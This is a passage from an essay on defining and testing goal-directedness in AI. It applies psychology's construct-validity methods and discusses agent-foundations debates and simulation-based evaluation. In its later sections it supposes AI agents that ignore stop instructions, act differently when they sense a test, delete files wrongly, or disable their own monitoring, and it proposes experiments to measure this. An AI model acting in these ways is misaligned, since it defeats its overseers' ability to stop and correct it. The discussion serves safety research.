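| Fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency caused by painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| An existing anxiety scale | 0.68 |
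| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

The result for sweating palms might mean only that ambitious students mind failing. The last row makes that unlikely, because ambition should correlate with career aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety can account for the whole pattern, though no single row is decisive.

Varied predictions count for more than many similar ones. One widely used personality scale came from studies of psychiatric patients diagnosed as "psychopathic". Later researchers found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl point out that clinicians who knew the scale could have guessed these results, although nobody could write a simple description of behaviour that covers both careless hunters and Broadway actors.

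Researchers could treat goal-directedness the same way. They might score 50 programs for goal-directedness, then check whether high scorers find new routes when someone blocks the usual one, and whether they stop working for an outcome that has lost its value. They would also check that the scores don't just track general ability. If the pattern held in programs of very different designs, it would be evidence that the score measures something real, though no single test could show this.

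When a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experimenter may have made a mistake. Defenders of the do-operator can choose among the same explanations when an observational estimate differs from a trial's result. As a safeguard, Cronbach and Meehl require anyone who changes the theory to fit a disappointing result to test the new version on fresh data.

They also concede that public validation is impossible unless users accept substantially the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people and another includes suppressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid may convince the first that it is invalid. People who disagree about whether thermostats are goal-directed are in a similar position. Replication Index's *Most published psychological measures are unvalid* (2019) says it is still unclear which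 criteria a measure has to meet, and warns that even a successful, replicable test of a theory can mislead if the measures are invalid. A theory of goals would need clearer rules than psychology has had, preferably set before the results come in.

### Proving theorems and comparing definitions

People who accept premise 5 could respond in at least four ways. Each response needs a possible outcome that its supporters would count as failure, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the response was an insight or just a clever formalism.

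One response is to formalize agency by reasoning rather than experiment, as Church and Turing formalized computation. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, writes that he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to his work. Chemists needed a lot of data because matter could have followed many different laws. But researchers have lived among agents all their lives, and he thinks the answers to his questions already follow from what people know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. He doubts that an experiment resolved any difficulty in Turing's 1936 paper, and points out that people invented general-purpose programming languages before they had general-purpose computers.

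He adds that he can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist, and that existing models don't show what he wants to understand. This argument weakens as AI agents become more capable.

A critic replying to Altair suspects that computation is a one-off, and that people remember the few intuitive ideas that turned out to have elegant definitions and forget the many that didn't. The critic also asks why anyone should trust a theory of agency that doesn't cover humans or current AI models, when both are available to study. Another commenter answers that Einstein's work on simultaneity and several of Galileo's concepts began as thought experiments. The critic replies that those ideas lasted because scientists later checked them against observations. That reply works for physics but not for computation, where equivalence proofs and Turing's analysis were enough without such checks.

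The programme would fail if separate groups kept producing definitions that classified the same systems differently, or if the theorems applied only to agents with unlimited computing power. Its supporters can always say that the proof will come later, so they should name definitions they expect to be equivalent and a date by which they expect to know. A single system that met one of these definitions but not another would then refute the prediction. Agreement would not be enough for the programme to succeed. If all the definitions excluded a hungry rat looking for food, people would have reason to think the definitions had converged on the wrong thing.

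Some people would respond to failure by not building the most powerful systems. A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* (IanWS, 2026) suggested shelving "the whole enterprise" if the only alternatives are useless theory and superficial experiments. IanWS agreed that preventing the development of superintelligence matters more than either kind of research until there are strong guarantees of safety.

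### Treating agency as many-sided

In *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth (2026) suggests that agency may be like life. Biologists know some general principles, such as evolution, and some thermodynamic limits. Most living things also share features such as DNA, but they use a huge variety of mechanisms, and no single formula covers them. Wyeth thinks that economics, decision theory, statistics and other fields already supply most of the concepts needed to describe agency. He thinks there is about a 65% chance that "confused" is the wrong word for the present state of knowledge. He would rather work on narrower questions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

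In the comments, someone asked Wyeth which of about twenty systems were agents. He said yes to a nematode worm, an ant swarm, a dog and Amazon (the company), and was undecided about a thermostat. He said no to evolution, although a coauthor of *Discovering Agents* had attributed a decision to it. The hard cases didn't trouble him, because he considers agents an "empirical cluster" of systems that share properties such as learning and planning, with no sharp boundary.

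The best reply came from a commenter who said people could have made the same argument about biology before Darwin, when they had plenty of facts and useful categories but lacked the ideas that later made sense of them. Another compared agency to space and time before Einstein, when physicists had accurate equations but still needed better concepts. Wyeth answers that he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that existing work on agency is probably more formal and unified than biology was in 1800. Neither side can prove its expectation, but Wyeth's view has the advantage that people can use it now.

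The claim that agents form a cluster can be tested. If they do, knowing that a system learns and adapts to obstacles should help predict whether it plans. Researchers could measure these properties separately in many systems and see how strongly they correlate, as psychologists did with anxiety. If the properties were nearly unrelated, "agent" would be a label for a mixed collection. Wyeth's advice would also fail if researchers kept finding that they couldn't solve the narrower problems without a general theory. One commenter expects this, because a self-modifying AI might change any feature that researchers had studied in isolation.

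### Watching simulations instead

Rajcic and Søgaard propose observing what systems do in realistic simulations instead of measuring their goals. They compare this to training pilots in simulators, where early mistakes hurt nobody. Experimenters would put AI agents in an environment with other agents, vary the conditions, and record whether the agents persist at something, follow norms or intervene to change what happens. The experimenters would not have to decide whether any agent intended the result.

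Research on animals gives Rajcic and Søgaard some support. They cite a finding by El-Gaby and colleagues that brain activity in mice tracked how far the animals had got through a task, and they take it to show that a mouse can reach a goal without representing it explicitly. If machines are similar, someone who searches a network for its goal may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the network is harmless, even though a simulation could reveal the harmful behaviour.

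An observer who records "persistence" is still attributing a goal, since she has to decide what the system is persisting at. She can avoid this by counting events such as deleted files or blocked commands. A more serious problem is what the philosopher Emily Sullivan calls link uncertainty, which here means doubt about whether the simulation resembles the real situation. Rajcic and Søgaard also concede that people's uses of AI keep changing, so a realistic simulation may soon be out of date. An AI model may also behave differently when it picks up signs that it is being tested.

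This response can be tested if the experimenters publish how often they expect certain harmful events in real use and other people then count them. If agents wrongly deleted files in 2 of every 1,000 simulated tasks but in 20 of every 1,000 real ones, the simulation was a poor guide. Very rare events are harder to predict this way, because even 3,000 simulated runs without a disaster show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. A company that runs a million tasks a day could still have hundreds of disasters a day.

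### Defining goals for a stated purpose

Researchers could also keep the word "goal" but tie it to a particular use. Rajcic and Søgaard accept measures of goal-directedness as tools if people use them only in suitable settings. Psychologists have an established version of this approach, called predictive validity. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer may not care how well a job applicant manipulates blocks, but the score may predict something he does care about. They add that one validates a principle for making inferences, not the test itself.

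Suppose we want to predict which AI agents will carry on with a task after someone tells them to stop. Supporters of rival theories each score the same 200 agents. The experimenters then tell a randomly chosen half of the agents to stop, and count how many in each half carry on. The half not told to stop shows how many would have stopped anyway. A score is useful for this purpose if it identifies the agents that ignore the instruction better than a simple alternative does, such as the agent's general ability or its record of following other instructions.

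Researchers can run this experiment and accept its result without agreeing on what a goal is. But a definition that passes may be useless for predicting how agents respond when someone blocks their route, so researchers could end up with a different definition for every question. Cronbach and Meehl described a similar problem in psychology. Counsellors often have to use a test to make predictions about unusual or even unique situations for which nobody has checked it, so they need a more general idea of what the test measures.

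A long record of successful predictions would help. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a questionnaire that scores people's interest in various occupations. Students with high engineering scores mostly turned out to be in engineering careers 19 years later. If thirty such scores predicted careers as expected, they say, it would be quibbling to have no confidence in the thirty-first. That is reasonable when the thirty-first occupation resembles the others. It is much less clear that thirty successful predictions about a machine's behavior on everyday tasks would justify confidence about what it will do the first time it can disable its own monitoring.
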